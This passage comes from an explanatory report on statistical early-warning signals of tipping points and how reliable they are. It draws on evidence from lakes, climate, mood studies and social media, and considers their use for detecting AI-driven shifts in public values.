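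Windows that do not overlap avoid the problem, but only four 50-week windows fit in the 200 weeks, and four values in random order form an unbroken rise once in 24 cases. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022) recommend the Mann–Kendall test in their *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* because it is much faster than simulation. But the textbook form of that test assumes independent values, so it would give far too many false alarms if applied directly to overlapping windows. Chen and colleagues also show that tau depends on window size, sampling rate and the length of the series, so an analyst cannot adopt a threshold from someone else's data.

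### Comparing with simulated series

A better way to judge tau is to see how large it gets when there is no tipping point. Dakos and colleagues fitted an autoregressive moving-average model to their detrended series, in which each value depends on earlier values and shocks in a way that doesn't change over time. They used the model to generate 1,000 artificial series of the same length, computed tau for each using the same windows, and compared the results with the tau of the real series.

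For autocorrelation, at most one in a thousand artificial series had a tau as high as the original series. For the standard deviation, which carries the same information as variance, about 7% did, so the rise narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The original series came from a simulated system that was approaching a tipping point, and it had almost five times as many observations as the 200-week poll.

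This kind of model suits polls because a slowly fading disturbance plus independent sampling error has exactly this form. A simpler model, in which each value depends only on the previous one, cannot represent sampling error separately. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes another option, which is to shuffle the series in a way that preserves its pattern of fast and slow fluctuations, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a model. With either method, the artificial series should include any known changes in sample size or survey mode. Otherwise, the real series may stand out only because the survey changed.

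The analyst should repeat the test with other settings. Dakos and colleagues tried windows from 25% to 75% of the series and a wide range of bandwidths. If tau changes sign when the window grows from 90 to 100 weeks, the rise reflects the choice of window rather than a change in public opinion. Chance results would look significant if the analyst picked the setting with the highest tau and compared it only with simulations run at that setting.

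It also helps to simulate series that approach a tipping point, to learn how often the procedure would detect the approach. *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* compares tau between epidemic simulations that approach a tipping point and ones that don't. *Anticipating Critical Transitions in Psychological Systems Using Early Warning Signals* (2023) reports similar tests for mental disorders, varying how often researchers measure, how strong the random shocks are, and how fast the tipping point approaches. Whether signals appeared depended strongly on the system, and they were very sensitive to noise. If the procedure detects only one in five simulated losses of stability, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of stability.

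### When outside noise grows

The simulated series have shocks of constant strength. If real shocks grow stronger, for example because AI-generated stories make each week's news more alarming, variance rises more in the real series than in the simulated ones, even though people recover as quickly as before. Requiring autocorrelation to rise as well is meant to prevent this false alarm.

Sampling error weakens this safeguard. Suppose shocks strengthen until the true variance rises from 1 to 3.1, while the true autocorrelation stays at 0.5. With 1,000 respondents, real movement then makes up a larger share of the variance in the poll results, so the observed autocorrelation doubles from 0.14 to 0.28. A real loss of stability would have raised it to 0.44, but 50 weeks of data can hardly distinguish 0.28 from 0.44. Variance and autocorrelation would therefore both rise and trigger a false alarm.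 Subtracting the sampling variance first, as described above, returns the expected autocorrelation to 0.5 both before and after the shocks strengthen.

The analyst can also test whether the real series differs from a second set of simulations, in which shocks grow stronger while recovery stays constant. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) take a more direct approach. They estimate the pull back to the stable state and the strength of the shocks separately, without assuming a particular equation. In their simulations, these estimates become highly uncertain near the transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that such methods need relatively long series.

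### TIPMOC: a curve against a straight line

Even a tau that passes these tests does not tell anyone how far away the tipping point is. Masuda (2026) tries to solve this in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, with a method called TIPMOC (Tipping via Power-law fits and Model Comparison). It uses the shape of the rise. Near a tipping point, variance should not just grow but grow faster and faster, following the power law

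variance = a × (u_c − u)^(−γ) + b.

Here u is the outside pressure and u_c is the level at which the system tips. The exponent γ is 0.5 for the kind of tipping point in the first section's standard equation and 1 for the kind in the norm equation. The constants a and b adjust the curve's height, and b can account for a steady amount of sampling error.

TIPMOC measures variance at successive levels of pressure and fits both this curve and a straight line to all the results so far. It compares the two fits using a corrected version of the Akaike information criterion, which penalises the curve for having four adjustable numbers when the line has two. TIPMOC raises an alarm when the curve scores better than the line by at least ten points at three consecutive levels.

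Masuda's main example is a system with two valleys that, without random shocks, tips at a pressure of 3.079. In one run, TIPMOC gave an alarm at 2.702 and estimated the tipping point at 3.185. Across 100 runs, it always gave an alarm in time, and 70% of its estimates were off by no more than 10% of the distance from the starting pressure to the tipping point. The estimates that came with the earliest alarms were far too low. When shocks lasted longer and the pressure levels were unevenly spaced, TIPMOC still gave an alarm in 99 of 100 runs, but its estimates were too scattered to be of much use.

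TIPMOC also avoided some false alarms that tau would have raised. In one simulated process, variance rises in a straight line and there is no tipping point. The average tau was 0.87, higher than the 0.78 in the system that does tip, yet TIPMOC raised no alarm in 100 runs. Recovery slows in this process but never stops, so neither a high tau nor a real slowdown in recovery shows that a tipping point lies ahead.

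The obstacle for surveys is the amount of data required. Masuda uses 100 observations at each level and starts fitting at the eighth level, so the earliest possible alarm comes at the tenth. That is 1,000 observations, or about 19 years of weekly surveys if the windows do not overlap. An alarm would take longer in practice, because the penalty is severe when there are few levels. At the eighth, the curve's squared error would have to be less than a twentieth of the line's. In the example above, the alarm came at the 44th of 50 levels, after 4,400 observations. Weekly surveys would take 85 years to collect that many, and they would provide less information, because Masuda spaced the observations far enough apart to make them almost independent.

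Overlapping windows would shorten the wait, and Masuda says TIPMOC can use them. But neighbouring variances would then share most of their data, so three wins in a row would be much weaker evidence. An analyst also rarely knows the pressure on a norm. Masuda suggests assuming it rises in equal steps. When this assumption was false, TIPMOC still detected 93% of the approaching tipping points. TIPMOC works only with variance and related measures, because autocorrelation cannot exceed 1 and so cannot follow a curve that grows without limit. Masuda did not test TIPMOC on real data.

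### Comparing regions or groups at one moment

Long series are hard to get, so a tempting alternative is to compare many regions at once instead of following a population for many weeks. If each region's average fluctuates around its own stable level, the regional averages should spread further apart as recovery slows. Each measurement would then need only one large survey.

But regions also differ for other reasons. In his theory paper, Masuda shows that the expected variance across regions is the sum of two parts: permanent differences between their stable levels, and temporary fluctuations around those levels. If permanent differences between 50 regions have a variance of 36 squared points, and the variance of the fluctuations rises from 1 to 3.1, the total rises by only 6%, from 37 to 39.1. A fluctuation that moves all regions together adds nothing to the variance across regions, so this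 comparison would not detect an AI assistant that shifts opinion across the whole country at once, however strongly the national average fluctuated.

Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) tested five standard spatial indicators in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*. They simulated four kinds of system, including epidemics and interacting species, on 40 networks in which some members had many more connections than others. The indicators were the variance across members, the spread relative to the average, two measures of the distribution's shape, and Moran's I, which measures how much neighbours resemble each other. None was reliable in all the situations they tried. For instance, when connections between members gradually weakened, the variance fell as the tipping point approached, because the connections had been making members different.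 *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* also reports indicators that fall before tipping, and concludes that tau alone is not useful for comparing them.

Bandara and colleagues propose removing the permanent differences between members before computing the variance. They record each member's average while the system is still far from tipping and subtract it from later values. The corrected variance rose on average across the networks in all ten of their test scenarios. In eight of them, the rise also steepened detectably before the tipping point in at least 85% of networks. Using a random fifth of the members worked almost as well as using the whole network.

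So far this evidence comes only from simulations, and surveys add two difficulties. The first is the cost of interviewing enough people. A national sample of 1,000 has only 20 people in each of 50 regions, which gives each regional average a sampling variance of 125. With 1,000 people per region, one snapshot would take 50,000 interviews. Even then, and even if the analyst knew every baseline exactly, the observed variance would rise only from 3.5 to 5.6, or about 1.6 standard errors. Surveying a random fifth of the regions would leave only ten, too few to measure a variance well.

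The other difficulty is uneven adoption of AI. If more people use AI assistants in half the regions, and opinion there gradually moves three points further than in the other half as a result, this alone would raise the corrected variance by 2.25, from 1 to 3.25. That is slightly more than in the case of lost stability, although every region is as stable as before. To rule out this explanation, the analyst would have to check whether the regions that moved most are also those where AI use has grown most.

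### Measuring recovery directly

All these indicators substitute for disturbing the system and timing its recovery. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call a slower recovery the most direct signal that a tipping point is near. They cite an experiment in which Veraart and colleagues disturbed a small laboratory population of aquatic organisms, which recovered more slowly as the tipping point approached.

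A persuasion experiment is a disturbance of this kind. In the side experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot's effect on attitudes to social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 SD in three weeks. These two figures alone give the same recovery rate as the full series, ln(0.168/0.101)/3 = 0.17 per week, or a half-life of about four weeks. The standard errors were 0.037 and 0.040, so a rough 95% range for the half-life runs from 1.5 weeks to infinity, which would mean no fading.

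Other experiments give similar results but don't narrow the estimate much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, which implies a half-life of roughly three to three and a half weeks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 at a later follow-up. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no detectable fading after two weeks in people's willingness to admit that they might be wrong, but its margin of error also allows a four-week half-life.

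To use recovery as an early-warning signal, researchers would have to repeat an experiment every year or so, with the same arguments and questions but new participants, and see whether the effect fades more slowly. If the recovery rate fell by two thirds, as in the polling example, 84% of the effect would remain after three weeks instead of 60%. To measure this difference at two standard errors, each experiment would need about 34,000 people if the initial effect was 0.168 SD, or about 7,400 if it was 0.36 SD, as in the open conversation about basic income. Two experiments of this smaller size, with three surveys per person, would take about 44,000 survey responses, fewer than half the interviews in two 50-week periods of weekly polling.

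But such an experiment measures how quickly scattered individuals recover, not how quickly the whole population does. In Masuda's theory, recovery depends both on each member's own pull towards its resting state and on the influence of the others, so individuals and the population can recover at very different rates.

A simple model shows how much more slowly a population can recover than one person. In the model, people return to their usual view on their own at a rate r, and friends and colleagues pull them towards the average view at a rate c. Someone persuaded alone recovers at the rate r + c. If everyone is persuaded at once, the average view moves too, so the social pull no longer helps and the population recovers at the rate r. The measured rate of 0.17 per week might consist of r = 0.05 and c = 0.12, in which case one person's shift would halve in about four weeks and a population-wide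 shift in about 14.

As the population approaches a tipping point, r falls to zero, but c may stay the same. The individual rate would then fall only from 0.17 to 0.12, and the half-life in the experiment would lengthen from about four weeks to six. Researchers could easily miss such a small change, even though the population had stopped recovering.

Researchers could randomly choose entire towns, workplaces or circles of friends to persuade, so that most of the people around each participant shifted too. This would bring the experiment closer to population-wide drift. If three quarters of the social pull came from within the group, the group would recover at 0.08 per week at first and 0.03 at the tipping point. The half-life of its shift would lengthen from about nine weeks to 23, which would be much easier to detect. However, the sample size would depend mainly on the number of groups rather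 than the number of people, and the experiment would deliberately shift the views of whole communities.

News events disturb the whole population without any experiment. But in the polling example, four weeks after a news story moves opinion by four points, the gap between the stable and the destabilised population is smaller than the sampling error of a single poll of 1,000 people. Analysts would have to average over many similar events, and there are rarely enough of them.

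## How often the signals have been right in ecosystems, climate and patients

If the tests in the previous section show a significant rise in both autocorrelation and variance, whoever receives that alarm needs to know how often such alarms are right. Sensitivity is the share of real shifts that follow an alarm, and specificity is the share of cases without a shift that have no alarm. Ecologists and psychologists have estimated both, and the signals have performed much better in experiments than in ordinary monitoring.

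### Lakes that researchers destabilised

In an experiment, researchers know that the system is losing stability because they are causing it. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes such an experiment on a whole lake. At the start, small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, and it held only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 42 more bass in three batches during 2008 and 2009. The bass bred, the small fish declined, and the quantity of algae began to swing widely. For comparison, the researchers left alone a nearby lake where bass already dominated. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

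Every summer day, the researchers measured chlorophyll, which shows how much algae the water contains. They computed the indicators over the preceding 28 days. In the summer of 2009, variance was at times far higher in the manipulated lake than in the comparison lake, and autocorrelation stayed close to one from about the end of June to early August. The lakes became similar more than a year later.

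That lead time is measured to the end of the shift. The food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. A similar warning about public values might come when the average was already moving, and a plot of the average would then show the change too.

Carpenter and colleagues designed the experiment to make detection as easy as possible. They changed the lake slowly relative to how often they sampled it and how fast plankton respond, and they had a second lake with the same weather for comparison. A weekly poll would need more than six months to collect as many observations as one of their 28-day windows. It would also have no comparison group unless the pollster could find a similar population that hardly used AI.

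Experiments with fertiliser gave similar results. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* describes six whole-lake additions of nutrients, five of which led to algal blooms. At least one indicator gave a warning before the peak in all but one case, and larger blooms produced more warnings. Requiring only one indicator is a lenient standard, because the researchers tracked two statistics for both algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, which gave them several chances to get a correct warning.

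*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* compares true and false alarms for each statistic separately. The standard deviation gave alarms 2.5 to 8.3 times as often when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. Autocorrelation did not give true alarms at a higher rate than false ones for any measured variable. This is a problem for the rule that both signals must rise, because fertilised algae may fluctuate more without recovering more slowly.

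### Ordinary monitoring of lakes and seas

Outside experiments, nobody controls the pressure and sampling is less frequent. Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, analysed 126 series on 55 groups of organisms, from plankton to seabirds, in six lake and marine systems. Signals preceded a transition in 13% of all cases, including false alarms. Helmich and colleagues, whose review of clinical studies appears below, misreport this result as signals preceding 13% of transitions in 126 ecosystems.

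Burthe and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each series and marked a turning point wherever the trend changed between rising, falling and flat. They then checked whether an indicator had changed significantly in the ten years before. The counts in the table are reconstructed from the percentages in their paper.

| | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Turning points after a signal | 19 | 16 |
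| Turning points without a signal | 61 | 64 |
| Signals without a turning point | 72 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 24% | 20% |
| Share of signals that were right | 21% | 15% |

Sensitivity was therefore nearly twice the quoted 13%, but still poor, and about four in five signals were false. Some of the successes may also be coincidences, because ten years is long enough for a turning point to follow a signal by chance. Burthe and colleagues tested the timing in the 35 series that had turning points. Only two showed a closer link between signals and turning points than random dates would give, which is about the number expected by chance.

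A change from a rising trend to a flat one is not necessarily a tipping point, though, so this was partly a test of the wrong thing. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tried to separate the two using plankton from nine lakes. They counted a shift as a tipping point, or critical transition, only if the amount of plankton jumped over time, jumped in response to a small change in temperature and nutrients, and clustered around two levels, and if there were signs that the lake could be in either state under the same conditions. Only four of the 18 combinations of lake and plankton type (plant or animal) passed.

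O'Brien and colleagues then tested the indicators on 44 series that were approaching a critical transition and 242 that were not. They favoured the indicators by removing trends and seasons with the method that worked best on the transitioning lakes, but most indicators still did no better than chance. The standard procedure from the previous section, a sliding window on one series at a time, was right about half the time with monthly data and 29% of the time with yearly data. Methods that combined several species did best, at 59% with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%.

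The lakes provided a median of 209 monthly observations. A pollster with four years of weekly data, like the 200 surveys in the previous section's example, would have a series about as long as those on which the indicators failed.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The best-known alarm in climate science concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north. In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported early-warning signals of its collapse in measurements of the ocean surface. Two years later, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used variance and autocorrelation to estimate that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

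In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami, Boers and two colleagues replied that the uncertainties are too large to support any date. Continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the forecast used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute. Early temperature measurements were sparse, and both the growing coverage and the methods for filling gaps can change variance and autocorrelation. The forecast also assumed a particular type of tipping point and a steady approach to it. When Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the data and assumptions, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

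The circulation has not collapsed, so this alarm cannot yet be judged right or wrong. The problem in dispute also arises in surveys when a pollster changes the sample size or survey mode. Boers's position shows that a researcher can believe, without contradiction, that a system is losing stability and that nobody can say when it will tip.

### Patients who rate their own moods

Clinical studies are closer to opinion monitoring, because they also collect people's repeated answers to the same questions. A phone typically prompts participants several times a day to rate statements such as "Right now, I feel happy". If a person's mood is a system with a healthy and a depressed state, it should recover more slowly from everyday upsets before a relapse.

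Early studies compared different people over about a week and found that those with more severe symptoms tended to have higher autocorrelation and variance in their moods. But a single week cannot show whether a person's recovery is slowing. *Early warning signals in psychopathology* (Schreuder, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) used such a snapshot to predict symptoms a year later. Participants, mostly adolescents, rated their feelings ten times a day for six days. Autocorrelation predicted a worsening in only one of four groups of symptoms. People with more persistent feelings of suspicion had become more distrustful and uneasy around others a year later, but autocorrelation did not predict worsening depression, anxiety or physical complaints.

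A real test has to follow the same person for months. The first such study followed one patient for 239 days and found rising autocorrelation before a relapse into depression. Helmich and colleagues list nine later studies, five of which allow estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. The table gives ranges for autocorrelation because most researchers tried several methods or settings.

| Participants | Mood ratings | Transitions / people without one | Sensitivity | Specificity |
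|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | daily for 183 days | 26 / 71 | 6–30% | 70–98% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 5 a day for 122 days | 15 / 9 | 25–36% | 75–84% |
| 42 adults in remission from depression | 10 a day on 24 days | 22 / 20 | 0% | 100% |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 19 / 18 | 37–42% | 78–94% |
| 41 adults in treatment for depression | 5 a day for 122 days | 9 / 32 | 6–44% | 73–97% |

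Sensitivity stayed below 50% throughout, so most transitions came without a warning. Variance did no better, at 11% to 38%. Helmich and colleagues reported false alarms in around a quarter of the people who had no transition. The study that found no alarms is a weak test because it collected ratings on only three days a week, and the gaps interfered with its statistical model.

The signals rarely had both high sensitivity and high specificity. In the studies of young adults and of people in treatment, a sliding window caught more transitions than a time-varying autoregressive model (the alternative without windows from the previous section), but it also gave far more false alarms. An alarm is useful only if it is more common before a transition than without one. *Anticipating Transitions in Mental Health in At-Risk Youths*, the original paper on the young adults, reports an average sensitivity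 of 26% and an average specificity of 75% across all its indicators and settings. On average, then, people about to get worse had a 26% chance of an alarm and everyone else had a 25% chance, so an alarm carried practically no information.

The best results come from the 43 adults in remission, where alarms preceded up to 42% of transitions and occurred in 6% to 22% of people who had no transition. That difference would be useful if it held up, but 42% is only eight of the 19 transitions, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 23% to 64%.

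Timing is another difficulty. In a year-long study of 29 adults with bipolar disorder, autocorrelation rose late in the run-up to manic episodes, but it rose during depressive episodes, not before them. Helmich and colleagues note that nobody has settled how early a warning may come and still count. An alarm two months before a relapse might be a success or a coincidence, and coincidence is even harder to rule out with Burthe and colleagues' ten-year limit.

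In all these studies, researchers analysed the data after collection had ended, when they already knew who had relapsed. A live monitor has to test again whenever new data arrive. With one independent test a month and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, a stable person would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would lower that chance but also miss more of the real transitions.

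Self-reporting causes some of the problems. In long studies, participants gradually use a narrower part of the rating scale, which lowers variance and can hide a real rise in it. Illness or a holiday can change how moods fluctuate without any loss of stability. A transition is also hard to define. Patients sometimes feel no better when their scores improve significantly, or report an important change that the questionnaire misses. Anyone testing a monitor of public values would likewise have to decide in advance how large and lasting a shift must be to count.

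A simpler method did better on data originally collected for early-warning signals. It sets upper and lower limits from a person's ratings during a stable period and raises an alarm when a moving average, weighted towards recent ratings, crosses them repeatedly. According to Helmich and colleagues, such alarms preceded 45–82% of transitions towards depression, depending on which mood was rated, but also occurred in 11–42% of people who stayed well. Researchers have tested this method, too, only on old data, and it needs weeks or months of stable ratings first. Unlike tests for critical slowing down, it detects changes in the average rating, which can give a warning because many people become more restless or worried before they become depressed.

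### Whether the tests were fair

Defenders of early-warning signals can argue that many of these tests had too little data or covered shifts that should not give a warning. Hastings and colleagues write that many proposed methods need longer and better data than ecologists have. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer argue that the slower a system responds, the longer the record must be to capture its recovery rate. Thirty years of data may therefore be plenty for plankton but far too little for a forest.

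The lake tests may also have used the wrong variables. O'Brien and colleagues computed many of their indicators on individual types of plankton, and they had no model for predicting which types would show slowing down most clearly. They also call their classification of shifts a "best guess", because only experiments or a model of the lake could confirm a critical transition.

These are good reasons not to reject the theory. Still, if the signals worked widely in practice, one would expect them to work especially in lakes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider the theoretical case for critical slowing down strongest in shallow lakes. Some of O'Brien and colleagues' nine lakes are deep, but ecologists had studied all nine for years, and the series that counted as critical transitions had passed several checks.

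The defence also makes the theory hard to test. Researchers can attribute a missing signal to the wrong kind of shift, and an apparent false alarm to a shift they overlooked. Helmich and colleagues conclude that the claim that signals precede major transitions is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to refute without better knowledge of the system. They suggest first looking for other evidence of tipping points, such as data that cluster around two levels or shifts that do not reverse as soon as the pressure eases.

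Marten Scheffer, who led the 2009 review that popularised the signals, has also become more cautious about prediction. In Resource (2017), a Wageningen University magazine, he says that a shift can never be predicted, and he prefers the term "indicators of resilience". O'Brien and colleagues likewise recommend measuring stability instead of predicting transitions. The claim that the signals measure stability is more modest, because a system can lose stability and then regain it without tipping. But it is harder to check, since an alarm with no shift afterwards would no longer count as false.

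The defence is of little help to someone monitoring public values. In a lake, Carpenter and colleagues could apply pressure slowly, choose a suitable variable and measure it often. A pollster can improve the data, but usually cannot know what kind of shift is coming or which question would reveal it.

### Studying only the shifts that happened

Early warnings appear to perform better in published case studies than in the tests above. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 20 years of case studies from many fields and found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of them. One likely reason is how researchers choose their cases. O'Brien and colleagues criticise earlier work for studying almost only systems that shifted.

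Such studies can measure sensitivity but not specificity. O'Brien and colleagues tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions. One version correctly flagged 92% of the monthly series that were approaching a critical transition, but it also flagged 80% of those that were not. Testing it only on the first group would not have revealed these false alarms. With yearly data, it flagged 88% of the transitioning series and 94% of the others, so an alarm was slightly less likely when a transition was approaching than when none was.

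Studying only known shifts can also create false signals. Suppose many populations are equally stable, and a few leave their valley by chance. To get out, opinion usually has to move up the slope for several surveys in a row without falling back. Such a run has high autocorrelation and variance even though recovery has not slowed. An analyst who studies only the populations that left will therefore find many of these runs. This explains the extra false positives in Boettiger and Hastings's simulations, described earlier, of systems that tipped by chance.

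An analyst studying a past shift also knows where to end the data series, and may be tempted to keep only the settings that give the clearest rise in the indicator. Resource describes a retrospective test by the Netherlands Institute of Ecology on five freshwater systems that had all shifted. Signals appeared before some of the shifts, but the indicators often disagreed. An analyst who reported only the indicator that worked in each system could make the method look far more reliable than it is.

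To avoid these biases, researchers would need to fix the questions and settings in advance, include many questions whose answers stayed stable, and record every alarm. They would also need to compute the indicators without knowing the outcome, then compare the alarms with what happened afterwards.

### How many alarms would be right

The probability that a shift will follow an alarm depends on the base rate, meaning how common shifts are among the cases being monitored, so even an accurate estimate of sensitivity is not enough to calculate it. Suppose a pollster tracks 200 survey items, 10 of which are about to shift, using a signal with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 75%, which is fairly generous by the standards of the clinical studies.

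- Of the 10 items about to shift, 40% give an alarm, which makes 4 true alarms.
- Of the 190 stable items, 25% give an alarm, which makes about 48 false ones.

Only 4 of the 52 alarms are right, or about 8%. Before looking at the indicators, the pollster would have given each item a 5% chance of shifting. An alarm raises this to 8%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 4%. If the pollster investigated all 52 items with an alarm, they would find four of the ten coming shifts, compared with two or three if they picked 52 items at random.

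The same indicator looks much better when about half of the participants have a transition, as in the study of 43 adults in remission.

| Items about to shift, out of 200 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 62% |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 35% |
| 10 | 4 | 48 | 8% |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Nobody knows what share of public values is close to an abrupt shift at any time, but 5% may well be too high. If the true share is 1%, or 2 in 200, nearly every alarm is false.

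The 48 false alarms are also only an average. Survey items are not independent, so a change of survey mode or a turbulent year in the news could affect dozens of them at once. The pollster might see hardly any false alarms for several years and then 100 in a few months. Such a cluster would look like strong evidence of a broad shift in values even if it had a single, harmless cause.

Requiring both autocorrelation and variance to rise would reduce false alarms but miss more real shifts. If the two indicators were independent and each had the rates above, only 16% of real shifts and about 6% of stable items would trigger both. There would be one or two true alarms and about 12 false ones, so roughly 12% of alarms would be right. In practice the reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller, because chance fluctuations tend to raise both indicators together.

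At a sensitivity of 40%, half of the alarms would be right only if no more than four of the 190 stable items gave a false alarm, which requires a specificity of about 98%. The time-varying model in the study of at-risk young adults came close, with a specificity of 95–98%, but its sensitivity was only 6–10%. Even at the top of both ranges, it would give one true alarm and about four false ones, and miss nine of the ten shifts.

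## Attempts to find early-warning signals in social data

Public opinion might behave differently from lakes and patients' moods, so the signals need to be tested on social data too. No published study seems to have used rising autocorrelation and variance over time to warn of a shift in survey measures of values, or to look for AI's influence. *Social Physics* (2026) lists social media activity, collective sentiment and polarisation among the areas where researchers have observed such signals. The closest individual studies, which use tweets, blog posts, views of car adverts and presidential approval ratings, are less encouraging.

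### Vaccine tweets and a measles outbreak

Pananos and colleagues also tested their model, the source of the norm equation used earlier, on real data. A measles outbreak started at Disneyland in California in late 2014. The share of the state's kindergarten children with the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine had been falling since 2010. They suspected that worry about the vaccine had been pushing the population towards a tipping point, and that the outbreak pulled it back by reminding people of the disease. If so, the signals should rise for several years before the outbreak and fall after it.

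The researchers collected tweets about measles and vaccination from March 2011 to October 2016. One set held 27,906 tweets with GPS coordinates in the US. Paid online workers sorted these into pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine and other. The second set held about two million tweets from users who gave a US location in their profile, including 273,454 from California. A machine-learning program sorted these. The researchers counted tweets of each kind per day, removed the slow trend, and computed variance and autocorrelation in sliding windows. They also computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They left out about three weeks around the peak of the outbreak.

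| Tweets before the outbreak | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine, California | rose | rose | rose |
| Pro-vaccine, US, profile location | rose | no rise | rose |
| Pro-vaccine, US, GPS | rose | rose | no rise |
| Anti-vaccine, California | rose | no rise | fell |
| Anti-vaccine, US, profile location | rose | no rise | fell |
| Anti-vaccine, US, GPS | rose | rose | fell |

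Variance rose in all six cases but autocorrelation rose in only three, so an analyst who required both to rise would have raised an alarm in only those three. For pro-vaccine tweets, every indicator that rose before the outbreak fell after it, but the two national indicators that had not risen before the outbreak rose after it. Google searches for "measles" and "MMR" mostly showed the expected rise and fall, more clearly in California than nationally.

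Tweet counts depend on how many people are talking about vaccines as well as on what they think, and larger counts usually fluctuate more. Pananos and colleagues argue that growth in Twitter's user base cannot explain why variance fell after the outbreak. But public interest in vaccines could have grown before the outbreak and faded afterwards, which would also make variance rise and then fall. The coefficient of variation partly addresses this problem because it adjusts for changes in the average count. The best evidence in the study therefore comes from the Californian pro-vaccine tweets, where all three indicators rose. Even there, overlapping windows inflate Kendall's tau, and the paper reports p-values for it without describing any correction.

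Even in the model, the indicators give inconsistent results. Pananos and colleagues simulated a population that approaches the tipping point and then retreats. Variance rose and then fell in 66% of runs, autocorrelation in 63% and the coefficient of variation in 67%. If an indicator rose or fell at random in each half of a run, about a quarter of runs would show this pattern. The simulations also covered 100 years with 20-year windows, whereas the tweets covered less than six years. The mixed national results therefore fit the theory, but they hardly test it because so many other outcomes would fit too. And since California never tipped, there is no way to tell how close it came to the tipping point.

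### What weekly data would miss

When Pananos and colleagues grouped the tweets by week instead of by day, the variance of pro-vaccine tweets still rose and fell, but their autocorrelation showed no trend or tended to decline before the outbreak. The likely reason is that a typical news item on social media holds attention for less than 24 hours.

Weekly data can show an early-warning rise in autocorrelation only if disturbances last for at least a few days. If the autocorrelation from one day to the next rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the autocorrelation of weekly totals rises only from 0.01 to 0.05, which is far too little to detect. If the daily figure rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the weekly one rises from 0.12 to 0.40.

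Attitudes may well last longer than tweets. In the side experiment by Velez and colleagues, half of a chatbot's effect remained after about four weeks. But that effect came from a deliberate conversation, and most week-to-week movement in a survey may come from news that people soon forget. If so, a weekly poll would show only the rise in variance, which stronger shocks could also cause. Before choosing a weekly design, a pollster therefore needs to know how long ordinary disturbances last.

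In *Forecasting infectious disease outbreak risks from vaccine sentiments on social media*, He and Bauch (2025) tried to improve on the standard indicators, which they say often struggle with noisy data. They trained two kinds of neural network on simulated vaccine sentiment. The simulations included occasional very large shocks, which are more common on social media than a bell curve would predict. On simulated data, the networks had higher sensitivity and specificity than variance and autocorrelation. On real data, the advantage they report is that the networks' results are easier to interpret.

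The accuracy of networks trained this way depends on how closely real opinion resembles the simulations. The vaccine model had at least matched records of vaccine uptake and disease in earlier tests. No similarly tested model exists for AI's effect on values, so it is unclear what a network should be trained on. EWSNet also gave many false alarms on lake data, which is another reason for caution.

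### Blog posts before unrest

In *Early Warning Signals of Tipping-Points in Blog Posts*, Slater (2012) of MITRE, a US research organisation, looked for signals before political events. Slater analysed 11,417 posts from 102 blogs over 700 days. Experts had identified two tipping points, on days 529 and 696. Slater withholds the place and dates because the data are sensitive, but describes the targets as events such as protests and uprisings.

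Slater tracked the daily number of posts and the percentages of positive and negative words. For each series, he combined autocorrelation, the coefficient of variation and skewness into one score, and recorded an alarm when the score moved more than two standard deviations from its running average. He repeated this with many window lengths and looked for days when a large share of them produced an alarm.

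A warning signal appeared in negative words about five weeks before the first event and 12 days before the second. In the number of posts, none appeared before the first event, but one appeared either 17 or 38 days before the second (the paper contains both figures). Positive words showed no signal before the first event, and their only spike before the second came 88 days ahead. If that spike does not count, there were warnings in three of the six combinations of series and event.

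This is weak evidence because an alarm could come from a fall in the score as well as a rise, and Slater acknowledges false positives. Positive words also produced peaks around days 180 and 250, which he links to "other less significant events". In a politically turbulent place, an analyst can find some event to match almost any alarm. A protest also does not show that values have changed, since people may protest to defend long-held values.

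### Electric cars and early farming societies

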